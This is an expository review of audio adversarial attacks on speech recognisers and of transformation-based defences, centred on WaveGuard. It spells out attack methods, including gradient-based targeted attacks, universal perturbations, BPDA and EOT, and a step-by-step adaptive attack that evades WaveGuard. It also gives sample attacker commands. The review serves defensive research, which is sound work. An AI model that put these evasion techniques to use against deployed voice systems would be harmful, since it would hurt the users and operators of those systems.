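# Generative-model and transformation defences against audio adversarial examples

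## Audio adversarial examples and how defences are judged

An audio adversarial example is a recording that an attacker has altered slightly so that a speech-processing system makes a mistake. The small signal the attacker adds is called the adversarial perturbation. The system may be a speech recogniser, which turns speech into text, or a speaker verification system, which decides whether a recording comes from a claimed speaker. To a listener, the altered recording sounds much like the original, perhaps with a faint hiss, but a speech recogniser returns a wrong transcript, often one the attacker chose.

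Some defences retrain the recogniser, while others leave it unchanged and alter the recording first. The latter may transform the recording, for instance by compressing it, or use a generative model, a network trained on natural audio, to produce a similar recording for the recogniser to process instead. How well such a defence seems to work depends heavily on how its designers tested it, and understanding the tests requires some idea of where the attacks come from.

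### From waveform to text, and back again

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked Mozilla's open-source version of DeepSpeech, a neural speech recogniser. Its design is simple enough to serve as the model case. Digital audio is a list of numbers, here 16,000 per second, each a 16-bit integer between −32,768 and 32,767. DeepSpeech divides the list into 50 frames per second and computes a set of features for each frame that describe how its energy is spread across frequencies. A recurrent neural network then processes the frames in order and, for each one, outputs a probability for each letter, for the space, and for a "blank" that stands for no character.

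The frame-by-frame output has fifty characters a second, more than anyone speaks, so it is shortened by merging runs of the same character and then deleting the blanks. For example, "a a b – – b" becomes "abb", where each dash is a blank. Many frame sequences shorten to the same phrase, and the phrase's probability is the sum of their probabilities. The connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss is the negative logarithm of that sum. It is close to zero when the phrase's probability is close to one, and it grows as the probability falls. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower this loss for the correct transcript.

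An attacker who has the weights can run the same machinery the other way. Every step from the samples to the loss is differentiable, so backpropagation gives, for each sample of the recording, the direction in which a nudge makes some chosen phrase more likely. The attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the recording. With x for the original recording, δ for the perturbation and t for the target phrase, Carlini and Wagner solve

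minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · CTC-Loss(x + δ, t), subject to dBₓ(δ) ≤ τ

The attacker looks for a perturbation with little energy that makes the target phrase probable, while keeping its loudness relative to the speech under a cap τ. The constant c sets how much extra energy the attacker will accept for a better match to the phrase. The search starts with a high cap, lowers it after each success, and stops when it can't find another solution. It takes up to 5,000 gradient steps, about an hour on one 2017-era graphics card. A single step along the gradient, which is often enough to fool an image classifier, did not produce a target phrase.

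### How large is a perturbation?

The maximum norm, written ‖δ‖∞ or L-infinity, is the largest absolute value of any sample in δ. The L2 norm, ‖δ‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared samples, so it grows with duration. A one-sample click of height 500 and a full second of samples at ±500 have the same maximum norm, 500, but their L2 norms are 500 and about 63,000.

Most papers on speech convert the maximum norm into a relative loudness in decibels:

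dBₓ(δ) = 20 · log₁₀(‖δ‖∞ / ‖x‖∞)

If a perturbation peaks at 500 and the speech peaks at 15,000, the ratio is 1/30. Its base-10 logarithm is about −1.477, and twenty times that is about −29.5, so the perturbation is about 29.5 dB quieter than the speech. Carlini and Wagner compare a 31 dB gap to the difference between background noise in a quiet room and a person talking. An increase of 10 dB raises the peak to roughly three times its height, and 20 dB raises it to ten times.

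None of these numbers measures what people hear. The same hiss can be inaudible under a loud vowel but obvious in a pause. Using them also assumes that the attacker adds a signal to the waveform. The attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) instead alters learned speech features and rebuilds the audio with a vocoder, a network that turns acoustic features back into sound, so a limit on added noise is a poor measure of this kind of change.

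### The attacks that recur

A targeted attack aims at a particular transcript, such as "browse to evil dot com", one of the phrases used to test the detector in *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021). An untargeted attack aims only at a wrong transcript. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) points out that success at the targeted task implies success at the untargeted one, so a targeted result is stronger evidence for an attack. It also points out that resistance to untargeted attacks implies resistance to targeted ones, so an untargeted test gives stronger evidence for a defence. In speech, a single misspelling technically counts as a wrong transcript but helps no attacker, so untargeted attacks need a threshold for how wrong the transcript must be.

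Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack succeeded every time on 100 recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice collection, with ten target phrases each. The mean perturbation was −31 dB, with a 95% range from −15 to −45 dB. A refined loss lowered the mean to −38 dB, but those examples reliably fooled only a simplified decoder. The attack's examples stopped working when played through a loudspeaker and recorded with a microphone. Adding random noise too weak to disturb the transcription of ordinary speech also removed the target phrase.

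*Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) addresses both weaknesses, audibility and fragility, with two attacks on Google's Lingvo recogniser. The imperceptible attack relies on masking, in which a loud sound hides quieter ones at nearby frequencies. It first finds a small perturbation that works, then removes the limit on the perturbation's maximum norm and pushes it below the speech's masking threshold at each frequency. All 1,000 examples produced their target sentences. Listeners who heard one clip at a time reported noise in 23% of these examples, compared with 19% of clean clips and 66% of Carlini and Wagner's examples. "Imperceptible" slightly overstates the result, because listeners who could compare an example with the original picked the original as more natural 66% of the time, where guessing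 would give 50%.

Qin and colleagues' robust attack optimises the perturbation over many simulated rooms with different sizes, echoes and microphone positions. In 100 simulated rooms not used in the optimisation, Lingvo returned the attacker's exact sentence for 63 to 65% of the robust examples, and for none of the imperceptible examples or Carlini and Wagner's. Every listener heard noise in the robust examples. A version combining the robust and imperceptible attacks succeeded about 50% of the time, and 83% of listeners still heard noise. Qin and colleagues did not get these examples to work through real loudspeakers. *Imperio* (2019) reports attacks that worked through loudspeakers against Kaldi, a recogniser that joins a neural network to older statistical components.

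A universal perturbation is one fixed signal that causes recognition errors when added to almost any recording. Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, built one for DeepSpeech by going through 5,000 recordings in turn. Wherever the current perturbation failed to garble the transcript, they computed a small addition that would, added it, and clipped the total to a maximum norm. With that norm at 300, about −32 dB, the perturbation garbled 89% of unseen recordings. It also garbled 42% on a WaveNet-based recogniser not used to build it. The attack is untargeted, but unlike a targeted attack, it needs no computation when it is used. *DUAP* (2026) extends the idea to a single perturbation that attacks both speech and speaker recognition.

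The attacks of Carlini and Wagner, of Qin and colleagues and of Neekhara and colleagues are white-box, meaning that the attacker knows the recogniser's weights and uses them to compute gradients. In *DUAP*, the attacker instead computes a perturbation on surrogate models, and it is expected to carry over to the real target. A black-box attacker can only submit recordings and see the output. For this setting, Alzantot and colleagues, in *Did you hear that?* (2018), used a genetic algorithm. It adds random noise to the least significant bits of a short spoken command, keeps the variants that the recogniser scores highest for the target word, recombines and mutates them, and repeats. *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications* (2022), a survey, puts its success rate at 87%. Because the attacker needs those scores as well as the final answer, Khare and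 colleagues, in *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems using Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization* (2018), rated the attack "grey-box" at best. Taori and colleagues, in *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems* (2018), moved from single words to phrases by following the genetic search with gradients estimated from queries. Such methods still need many queries, according to *Adversarial Attacks on ASR Systems* (2022).

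Recognisers newer than DeepSpeech and Lingvo are also vulnerable. Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, studies attacks that suppress part of the output of Whisper, OpenAI's recogniser. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, extends Carlini and Wagner's approach to audio played through the air, and reports that making a perturbation harder to hear tended to make it more robust but required much more computation. Qin and colleagues found the opposite relation between audibility and robustness, so it may depend on the recogniser or the method.

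### Counting errors

Word error rate (WER) is the number of word substitutions, deletions and insertions that separate a transcript from a reference, divided by the number of words in the reference. Character error rate (CER) does the same with characters, but papers use different divisors. Neekhara and colleagues divide by the length of the original transcript, and count an attack as successful if the CER is above 0.5. *WaveGuard*, by Hussain and colleagues, divides by the length of the longer transcript. If "cat" becomes "catalogue", the six insertions give a CER of 2.0 under the first rule and 0.67 under the second. Neekhara and colleagues report a mean CER of 1.11, which is impossible under the *WaveGuard* definition.

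What WER measures also depends on the reference transcript. WER against the true transcript measures how much an attack corrupts the transcription and how much a defence restores it. WER can also be computed against the attacker's target phrase, in which case a lower figure means the attack came closer to succeeding. Sentence-level accuracy, the share of recordings whose transcript matches the reference exactly, is stricter than either. On clean speech, Lingvo had a WER of 4.47% but a sentence-level accuracy of only 58.6%.

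For tasks with a fixed set of answers, such as short commands, the usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the system still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Robust accuracy under one attack is only an upper limit on the figure under the best attack of the same size. It means very little unless the attack's size and the attacker's knowledge are also stated.

Detectors need a different measure from purifiers. Purification changes the recording so that the perturbation loses its effect, and it succeeds if the speech recogniser then produces the right transcript. Detection only has to flag a recording as adversarial. WaveGuard, for instance, compares the transcripts from before and after a transformation and flags the recording if they differ too much. A transformation that disrupts the attacker's phrase without restoring the speaker's is therefore useful in a detector,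 even though it is a poor purifier.

The standard metric for a detector is AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen adversarial recording higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUC averages over all alarm thresholds, but a working system has to use one threshold and accept the false alarms it produces.

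### What the attacker knows

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), published a year before their attack on speech, Carlini and Wagner set out the three levels of attacker knowledge that are usually assumed. A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a defence exists and attacks the system as if it were undefended. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of defence and how it was trained, but does not have the trained version. A perfect-knowledge attacker has everything, including the defence's parameters. These levels describe knowledge of the defence, while "white-box" often describes only knowledge of the recogniser. This difference causes much confusion, because an attack can use every weight of DeepSpeech and still be a zero-knowledge attack on the defence in front of it.

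An adaptive attack is designed with a particular defence in mind. In the white-box setting of *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), the attacker knows the distribution of a randomised defence's random choices but not the specific values it will draw. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also reject artificial limits on the attacker's computing power. In their view, a defence does not become more robust by slowing an attack from one second to ten.

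Many defences that process the input have no usable gradient because they round values, discard detail or run a long internal search. Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to attack such defences. The attacker runs the real defence g in the forward pass, so that the recogniser f receives what it would receive in use, and replaces g in the backward pass with a differentiable function that behaves similarly. Since a purifier should leave ordinary input almost unchanged, g(x) ≈ x, the simplest replacement is the identity function. The attacker then computes the gradient of f at g(x) and applies it unchanged to x. Each step is slightly wrong, but the errors tend to average out over many steps. Using the replacement in both passes works far worse or fails, because the attacker is then attacking a different system. The designers of PixelDefend, a generative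 purifier for images, reported 46% accuracy under attack and dismissed an end-to-end attack as impractical, but BPDA reduced the accuracy to 9%. BPDA also succeeded in 45% of attempts against Defense-GAN, which replaces an image with the nearest output of a generator.

If a defence shifts or adds noise to each input at random, the gradient from one run is specific to that run and may mislead on the next. Attackers get around this with expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimises the average loss over the distribution of random choices. At each step, the attacker draws fresh choices r₁ to rₙ and follows the mean gradient, (1/n) · Σ ∇f(x; rᵢ). *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced EOT to make objects that fool a classifier from any angle, including a 3D-printed turtle that was labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. Qin and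 colleagues' robust attack uses EOT to average over rooms instead of camera angles. A wider distribution generally requires a larger perturbation, so randomness can make an attack louder even where it does not prevent it. For defences that are both random and non-differentiable, attackers combine EOT with BPDA.

Carlini and Wagner's fragile examples show why testing a defence only on old attacks is weak evidence that it works. Their optimiser finds the quietest perturbation that fools the recogniser without any processing. This leaves no margin, so almost any processing of the recording stops the recogniser from producing the target phrase. When they included the processing in the optimisation, the target phrase survived random noise with a perturbation about 10 dB louder, and MP3 compression with one about 15 dB louder. Forcing the attacker to use a louder perturbation helps the defender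 somewhat, but much less than a near-perfect score on stored examples might have suggested.

Research on image defences supports this. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven seemed strong because of broken gradients. Their attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. By 2020 nearly all new defences came with adaptive tests, yet Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of all thirteen they examined. Among other flaws, some of the original tests reused an attack designed for another defence, and others optimised a loss that was a poor guide to whether the attack would succeed. One of the thirteen was a speech defence that transcribed the opening part of a recording and compared the result with the opening part of the full transcript. Hussain and colleagues report that the redesigned attack fooled it every time. *The Attacker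 Moves Second* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about defences for language models, and advises against using fixed sets of attacks to measure robustness.

Hussain and colleagues nonetheless doubt that the failure of these defences on images means they will fail on speech. A speech recogniser chains feature extraction, a sequence model and a language component. A perturbation must still produce one exact sentence after the defence reduces the audio to a coarse description and reconstructs it, which is considerably harder than changing a single image label.

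## WaveGuard: comparing transcripts before and after a transformation

WaveGuard, by Hussain and colleagues, detects adversarial perturbations by exploiting their fragility. It transcribes each recording twice, once as received and once after a transformation, and flags the recording if the transcripts differ too much. It needs no retraining and works with any speech recogniser. Other researchers had already tried similar processing, at first hoping to remove the perturbation altogether.

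### Earlier work with compression

MP3 shrinks files by discarding sound that a model of human hearing predicts listeners will not notice. *MP3 Compression To Diminish Adversarial Noise in End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2020) argues that MP3 might remove adversarial perturbations, because attackers who want to go unnoticed tend to put them in the same parts of the audio.

*ADAGIO* (Das, Shanbhogue et al., 2018) tested this on DeepSpeech with 500 examples made by Carlini and Wagner's attack. Without compression, DeepSpeech returned the attacker's exact phrase for 92.45% of them. After compression with MP3 or AMR, a codec designed for speech, it never did. However, it still mostly failed to recover the speaker's words. The WER against the true transcript was 1.287 under attack and fell only to 0.780 with MP3 and 0.666 with AMR. Clean, uncompressed recordings had a WER of 0.369, which AMR raised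 to 0.488.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, found a similar gap on one-word commands. Rounding every sample to the nearest multiple of 256 cut the success rate of Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack from 84% to 2.1%, but restored the original label for only 63.8% of the adversarial clips. Yang and colleagues concluded that such transformations were too weak, since attacks that took them into account succeeded at least 90% of the time. They instead proposed comparing opening segments, the defence that Tramèr and colleagues later defeated.

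Rajaratnam, Shah and Kalita (2018), in *Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples*, used preprocessing for detection rather than recovery. They flagged a one-word command if its predicted label changed after processing. They tested six methods on 1,800 clips from the genetic attack and 1,800 benign clips. Speex, a codec for internet calls, was the best single method, with a precision (the share of flagged clips that were adversarial) of 93.7% and a recall (the share of adversarial clips flagged) of 88.5%. MP3 had the same precision but a recall of only 70.7%. A band-pass filter, which keeps only the frequency range of speech, had a recall of 40.6%.

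Flagging a clip as adversarial when at least two of the six methods changed its label gave 93.5% precision and 91.2% recall. The adversarial clips that this rule missed had more of their perturbation at low frequencies, where speech is also found. Rajaratnam and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could put the perturbation there on purpose.

### The rule, worked through

A one-word classifier either changes its answer or doesn't, while a sentence can change by a single letter. WaveGuard therefore needs a measure of how much the transcript has changed, and uses the CER. If g is the transformation and C(x) is the recogniser's transcript of recording x, WaveGuard flags x when

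CER(C(x), C(g(x))) > t

Because WaveGuard's version of the CER divides by the length of the longer transcript, it lies between 0 and 1.

One test clip contains the sentence "i'm sure i don't know what you're talking about". Carlini and Wagner's attack made DeepSpeech transcribe it as "browse to evil dot com". After WaveGuard's filtering transformation, DeepSpeech returned "srown to withe cot gom". It takes three edits to turn "browse" into "srown", five to turn "evil" into "withe", and one each for "dot" and "com". Both transcripts have 22 characters including spaces, so the CER is 10/22, or about 0.45. This is above the 0.32 threshold for filtering with DeepSpeech, so WaveGuard flags the clip. Without an attack, none of the five transformations changed the clip's transcript, so the CER was zero.

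The rule can also miss an attack if the attacker's command survives the transformation almost intact. Qin and colleagues' robust attack made Lingvo transcribe another clip as "hey google cancel my medical appointment". After quantisation, Lingvo returned "hey de laggle cancel my medical appointment". The two transcripts differ by six edits over 43 characters, or 0.14, which is below the 0.26 threshold for quantisation with Lingvo.

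Hussain and colleagues attacked 50 other clips and, for each transformation and recogniser, chose the threshold that best separated benign from adversarial audio. The thresholds range from 0.26 to 0.48, which allows for a good deal of harmless change in the transcript. The ten edits in "srown to withe cot gom" would not have exceeded the 0.48 threshold for down-sampling.

### What the five transformations discard

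Quantisation rounds each sample to one of a small number of levels. A 16-bit recording has 65,536 possible values, and WaveGuard reduces them to 6 bits, or 64 values. If the levels are evenly spaced, they are 1,024 apart. Most samples therefore round to the same level with or without a perturbation that never exceeds 100, the cap that Hussain and colleagues cite for Carlini and Wagner's attack. Rounding also adds errors of up to 512, which can mask what remains of the perturbation.

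Down-sampling reduces the 16,000 samples per second to 6,000, and interpolation then fills in the missing ones. A signal with 6,000 samples per second can carry frequencies only up to 3,000 Hz, so the transformation loses the original frequencies between 3,000 and 8,000 Hz. Speech survives this fairly well because most of its frequencies lie between 300 and 3,000 Hz, according to *aaeCAPTCHA* (Hossen and Hei, 2022). A perturbation may include frequencies outside that band unless the attacker restricts it.

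Filtering also works on frequencies, but it adapts to the recording and makes unwanted frequencies quieter instead of removing them. WaveGuard computes the magnitude-weighted average frequency of each frame and takes the median, C, over all frames. A high-shelf filter then reduces everything above 1.5 × C, and a low-shelf filter reduces everything below 0.1 × C. If C is 1,000 Hz, sound between 100 and 1,500 Hz passes unchanged. The gain is set to −30. If that is in decibels, sound outside the band keeps about 3% of its amplitude.

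#### Mel spectrograms and Griffin-Lim

The fourth transformation reduces the recording to a mel spectrogram and rebuilds a waveform from it. The short-time Fourier transform (STFT) divides the waveform into short overlapping frames and gives a magnitude and a phase for each frequency in each frame. The magnitude is the strength of that frequency, and the phase is the position of the wave within its cycle. WaveGuard discards the phases and merges the magnitudes into 80 bands, which are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, as in human pitch perception. It then takes the logarithms of the merged magnitudes because people hear loudness on a roughly logarithmic scale.

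To go back, WaveGuard undoes the logarithm and uses an approximate inverse of the mel step to spread each band over its original frequencies. It then has magnitudes but no phases, and without phases it cannot compute a waveform directly. A standard way to estimate them is the Griffin-Lim algorithm, published in 1984. Wu and Rajan (2021), in *Catch Me If You Can*, describe it as a short loop:

1. Choose random phases.
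2. Combine them with the known magnitudes and apply the inverse STFT to get a waveform.
3. Apply the STFT to that waveform, which gives new magnitudes and new phases.
4. Discard the new magnitudes, keep the new phases, and return to step 2.

It may seem odd that this recovers anything, since the phases start out random. The reason, as *From Spikes to Speech* (2025) explains, is that the frames overlap and so share information. The same stretch of sound appears in several frames, and most combinations of phases would make those frames contradict each other. Each pass through the waveform forces them to agree a little better. With Y for the target STFT and X for the STFT of the current waveform, the algorithm tries to minimise

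Σ (|X(m, ω)| − |Y(m, ω)|)²

summed over all frames m and frequencies ω. Griffin and Lim proved that every pass lowers this error until the algorithm settles. The waveform it settles on need not be the original, and *Estimating a Signal from a Magnitude Spectrogram via Convex Optimization* (2012) reports that it often isn't, even after several random starts. Typical faults include extra reverberation, according to *Phase reconstruction from amplitude spectrograms based on von-Mises-distribution deep neural network* (2018). *Deep Griffin-Lim Iteration* (2019) adds that the algorithm often needs many passes and takes no account of what kind of signal it is rebuilding. Griffin-Lim would treat speech and a slamming door alike, whereas the neural vocoders in some later defences learn from recorded speech.

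Imperfect reconstruction is useful to a detector as long as the recogniser can still transcribe the speech. DeepSpeech computes its features from magnitudes and ignores phase. Even so, Hussain and colleagues found that the errors in the estimated magnitudes and phases are large enough that DeepSpeech computes different features from the rebuilt audio than from the adversarial input.

#### Linear predictive coding

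The last transformation, linear predictive coding (LPC), is based on a simple model of how people speak. The vocal cords or the breath produce a source signal e, and the throat and mouth act as a filter that shapes it. In the model, each sample is a weighted sum of the p samples before it, plus the source:

x(n) = a₁x(n−1) + a₂x(n−2) + … + aₚx(n−p) + e(n)

With p = 2 and weights of 1.6 and −0.9, if the last sample was 100 and the one before it was 80, the prediction is 1.6 × 100 − 0.9 × 80 = 88. If the actual sample is 95, the source contributed the remaining 7. LPC analysis chooses the weights that minimise the average of e(n)², which is an ordinary linear regression.

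WaveGuard splits the audio into 25-millisecond windows of 400 samples, each overlapping the next by half, and fits 20 weights to each window. It then replaces the source signal with random noise and passes the noise through the filter defined by the weights. This removes the pitch of the voice, since a voiced sound has a regular pulse and noise does not. The weights still describe how the vocal tract shapes each sound, which is usually enough for a recogniser to identify the words. A perturbation survives only if it changes the weights, which requires changing something close to the phonetic content of the speech.

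### Choosing how much to discard

All of these transformations except filtering have a setting that controls how much they discard, and detection gets worse at either extreme. At 16 bits, quantisation changes nothing, so both transcripts are identical for every recording, adversarial or not, and the AUC can be no better than 0.5, the same as guessing. With very few bits, the speech becomes so distorted that benign transcripts change as much as adversarial ones, and the detector again can't distinguish them.

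Hussain and colleagues searched for the best intermediate settings, using examples from Carlini and Wagner's attack. They tried 4 to 16 bits for quantisation, sampling rates from 2,000 to 16,000 Hz, 5 to 256 mel bands, and 4 to 40 LPC weights. For most transformations the AUC rose and then fell across the range, as expected. The mel transformation worked well over a wide range of band counts. Hussain and colleagues suggest this is because phase estimation distorts the audio even when the spectrogram keeps plenty of detail. They did not run this search for filtering.

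### Results against attackers unaware of the defence

For the main test, Hussain and colleagues took the first 100 clips in the Common Voice test set and used four attacks to make four adversarial versions of each. Two of the attacks were on DeepSpeech. Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack succeeded on every clip, and Neekhara and colleagues' universal perturbation pushed the CER above 0.5 on 81% of them. The other two were on Lingvo. Qin and colleagues' imperceptible attack succeeded every time, and their robust attack succeeded 47% of the time. For each targeted example, Hussain and colleagues picked one of four phrases at random, such as "hey google" or "this is an adversarial example".

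Each cell below gives the AUC, then the detection accuracy, which is the share of benign and adversarial clips the detector classified correctly at its fixed threshold.

| Transformation | Carlini and Wagner | Universal | Qin, imperceptible | Qin, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down-sampling to 6,000 Hz | 1.00 / 100% | 0.91 / 88% | 1.00 / 100% | 1.00 / 100% |
| Quantisation to 6 bits | 0.99 / 98.5% | 0.92 / 88% | 1.00 / 99% | 0.93 / 95% |
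| Shelf filtering | 1.00 / 99.5% | 0.92 / 86% | 1.00 / 100% | 1.00 / 100% |
| Mel spectrogram, 80 bands | 1.00 / 100% | 0.97 / 92% | 1.00 / 100% | 1.00 / 100% |
| LPC, 20 weights | 1.00 / 100% | 0.91 / 83% | 1.00 / 100% | 1.00 / 100% |

Against targeted attacks, these results are close to perfect. Settings tuned on one attack against DeepSpeech also worked for two others against a different recogniser, which is reassuring. The result for the robust attack is perhaps the most surprising, because Qin and colleagues built it to survive echoes and changes of room. Surviving a simulated room apparently did not help it against most of these transformations, although it did better against quantisation. All these figures are for attackers who did not know about WaveGuard. When Hussain and colleagues designed attacks with the defence in mind, three of the five transformations failed against fairly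 quiet perturbations.

The universal perturbation was the hardest to detect, with accuracy between 83% and 92%, which Hussain and colleagues attribute to its goal. A targeted attack replaces the speaker's sentence with an unrelated one, so when a transformation disrupts the attack, the transcript changes almost completely. The universal perturbation only garbles the original transcript. In one example it turned "why didn't o call you back", DeepSpeech's transcript of the clean clip, into "there ae little ied ne callyuack". After LPC the transcript was "litwoted no col yo back". Both are garbled forms of the same sentence and share many letters, so the CER between them is lower than for two unrelated sentences.

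Two other factors may have contributed. Hussain and colleagues allowed the universal perturbation to reach 400, four times the cap they cite for Carlini and Wagner's attack, so more of it may survive processing. They also appear to have kept the clips on which the perturbation had little effect, and such clips are hard to detect.

An independent test by Wu and Rajan supports the explanation based on the attack's goal. Their attack is untargeted and needs no access to the recogniser. It finds the parts of a recording that louder sounds mask and either amplifies them up to the limit of audibility or deletes them. On DeepSpeech and Common Voice clips, WaveGuard's AUC against four versions of this attack was between 0.52 and 0.56, barely better than guessing. The deleting version adds no signal, so a transformation has nothing to remove.

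WaveGuard's AUC against Carlini and Wagner's attack was only 0.67 in this test, compared with 0.99 to 1.00 in the original one. To compare the attacks fairly, Wu and Rajan took the garbled transcripts from their own attack and used them as targets for Carlini and Wagner's, instead of unrelated commands. These targets are already close to the speaker's real sentence, so the transcript changes less when the perturbation fails. Wu and Rajan do not name the transformation they used, which makes the exact size of the drop hard to interpret. Still, WaveGuard's near-perfect scores seem to depend on the target being very different from what the speaker said. Changing "do not pay" to "do now pay", for example, takes one edit in ten characters, a CER of 0.1, which is well below all of WaveGuard's thresholds.

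### Detecting an attack without recovering the words

Hussain and colleagues measured recovery separately, as the CER between the recogniser's transcripts of the clean clip and the transformed adversarial clip. A low CER means that the transformation roughly restored the clean clip's transcript.

The transformations recovered the original transcript best for Qin and colleagues' imperceptible attack. One such example made Lingvo transcribe "this is no place for you" as "hey google". Four of the five transformations restored the sentence exactly, and the fifth, filtering, gave "but it is no place for you". Hussain and colleagues take this as a sign that the perturbation is especially fragile.

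The robust attack gave much worse results. In one clip, the speaker said "he did find it soon after dawn and not far from the sand pits", but Lingvo transcribed the attacked audio as a request to cancel a medical appointment. After the mel transformation, the transcript became "lady galogolfe and lygam amethurical appointment". This still contains the attacker's word "appointment", but it is different enough from the attacker's sentence to raise an alarm. Nobody could guess the original sentence from it.

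For Carlini and Wagner's attack, recovery depended on the transformation. Filtering produced "srown to withe cot gom", while quantising the same clip gave "i'm sure i don't know what you' talking about", which is nearly right. Quantisation also worked on the universal example, returning "why didn't i call you back". This is presumably what the speaker said, but it counts as one error because the reference is DeepSpeech's transcript of the clean clip, which contains the mistaken "o".

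Hossen and Hei added untargeted perturbations to audio CAPTCHAs, the spoken puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, so that a bot's speech recogniser would fail. They then tried to recover the words, as a bot's owner might, with five kinds of preprocessing, including quantisation, down-sampling and compression. Most of these attempts failed. A system that uses WaveGuard therefore can't safely act on the transformed transcript after an alarm and has to reject the command or ask the user to repeat it.

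### Running time and false alarms

WaveGuard runs the recogniser twice for every recording, which roughly doubles the computation. If the two runs happen in parallel, only the transformation adds to the user's wait. On an Intel Xeon processor, DeepSpeech took an average of 2.540 seconds per clip and Lingvo took 4.212. Quantisation added 0.001 seconds, filtering 0.035, down-sampling 0.148, the mel transformation 0.569 and LPC 0.781. With DeepSpeech, the mel transformation lengthens the wait by about 22% and LPC by about 31%.

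False alarms are likely to be a bigger problem than delay. Suppose that one command in 100,000 is an attack, and that a detector catches every attack but also flags 1% of ordinary commands. Out of 100,000 commands, it raises one true alarm and about 1,000 false ones (99,999 × 0.01), so only about 0.1% of its alarms are real. To raise only one false alarm per attack, it would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000.

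The same arithmetic applies to the precision figures of Rajaratnam and colleagues, whose test set was half adversarial. On that set, 93.5% precision and 91.2% recall imply that their detector flagged about 6.3% of benign clips. If one command in 100,000 were an attack, the detector would raise roughly 6,300 false alarms for each attack.

Hussain and colleagues recognise that a voice assistant needs an extremely low false-alarm rate. They report that WaveGuard still caught a very high share of Carlini and Wagner's examples, and of Qin and colleagues' imperceptible ones, at thresholds where it flagged no benign clips. But the test used only 100 benign clips. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would flag none of 100 clips about one time in twenty, so the test cannot rule out a rate near 3%, or 3,000 false alarms per attack in the example above. Showing with the same confidence that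 the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 ordinary recordings without a false alarm.

In Rajaratnam and colleagues' test, false alarms were more common for recordings that the speech model had mislabelled. The model had correctly labelled 92.7% of the benign clips that passed, but only 40.4% of those that the detector wrongly flagged. Some of these alarms might be welcome, since the system would have got the command wrong anyway. If WaveGuard behaves the same way, it will most often interrupt the people whose speech the recogniser already transcribes least accurately.

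## WaveGuard against an attacker who knows the defence

WaveGuard flags a recording when a transformation changes its transcript too much. An attacker who knows this will look for a perturbation that gives the same command with and without the transformation. Hussain and colleagues tried to build such perturbations for each of their five transformations and measured how loud they had to be. Their attacker knows the weights of DeepSpeech, the transformation and its settings.

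### Two transcripts, one target phrase

Carlini and Wagner's attack lowers a single CTC loss, and the adaptive attack adds a second one for the transformed recording. With y for the target phrase, ℓ for the CTC loss and g for the transformation, the attacker solves

minimise c · ‖δ‖₂² + c₁ · ℓ(x + δ, y) + c₂ · ℓ(g(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ < ε

The first loss draws the transcript of the recording itself towards the phrase, and the second does the same for the transcript of the transformed recording. If both transcripts match the phrase, the CER between them is zero and WaveGuard raises no alarm. Hussain and colleagues gave the two losses equal weight (c₁ = c₂ = 1) because they were of similar size. They dropped the ‖δ‖₂² term, so only the bound ε limits the perturbation. The search runs as follows:

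1. Start with δ = 0 and a bound of 500, 1,000 or 4,000.
2. Compute both losses and the gradient of their sum with respect to δ.
3. Move every sample of δ by 10, up or down, in whichever direction lowers the sum.
4. Clip δ to the current bound.
5. If both transcripts match the phrase exactly, save δ and multiply the bound by 0.8.
6. Return to step 2, for 5,000 steps in all, then output the last δ saved. If there is none, output the final δ.

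Each success lowers the bound, which makes the next success harder. The bound falls from 500 to 400, then to 320, and is about 84 after eight successes. With no defence, the search ended at a mean peak of 81, 45.3 dB below the speech.

### Finding a usable gradient

Step 2 needs a gradient for the transformation. For quantisation and filtering, Hussain and colleagues used BPDA with the identity function, also called a straight-through estimator. This is a fair approximation if the transformation changes each sample only slightly.

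The approximation failed for LPC, probably because LPC rebuilds the recording from random noise, so its output samples no longer correspond to the input samples. WaveGuard detected every adversarial clip, even with a bound of 16,000, which made the perturbation louder than the speech. The untransformed recordings did not produce the target phrase either. Their transcriptions had a mean CER of 0.34 against it, although a perturbation with a peak of 81 is normally enough to produce the target. The useless gradient for the second loss had apparently also kept the attack from minimising the first. LPC would have looked unbreakable if Hussain and colleagues had tried only this approximation.

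The straight-through estimator also failed for the mel transformation, and it gave loud perturbations for down-sampling. Hussain and colleagues therefore wrote differentiable versions of all three transformations. The down-sampling version uses bilinear interpolation. The mel version computes the STFT, applies the mel step as a matrix multiplication and then runs the Griffin-Lim loop, so gradients flow back through every iteration. The LPC version solves the regression for the filter weights and resynthesises each window from them. The attack still runs the original defence in the forward pass and uses these versions only to compute gradients.

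The WaveGuard evaluation also fixed the random seed for LPC, so the attacker knew exactly which noise the defence would use. This attacker is stronger than the white-box attacker defined by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, who knows the distribution of the random choices but not their values. A real system could draw fresh noise for every recording, and the attacker would then need EOT and probably a louder perturbation.

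### How loud the perturbations had to be
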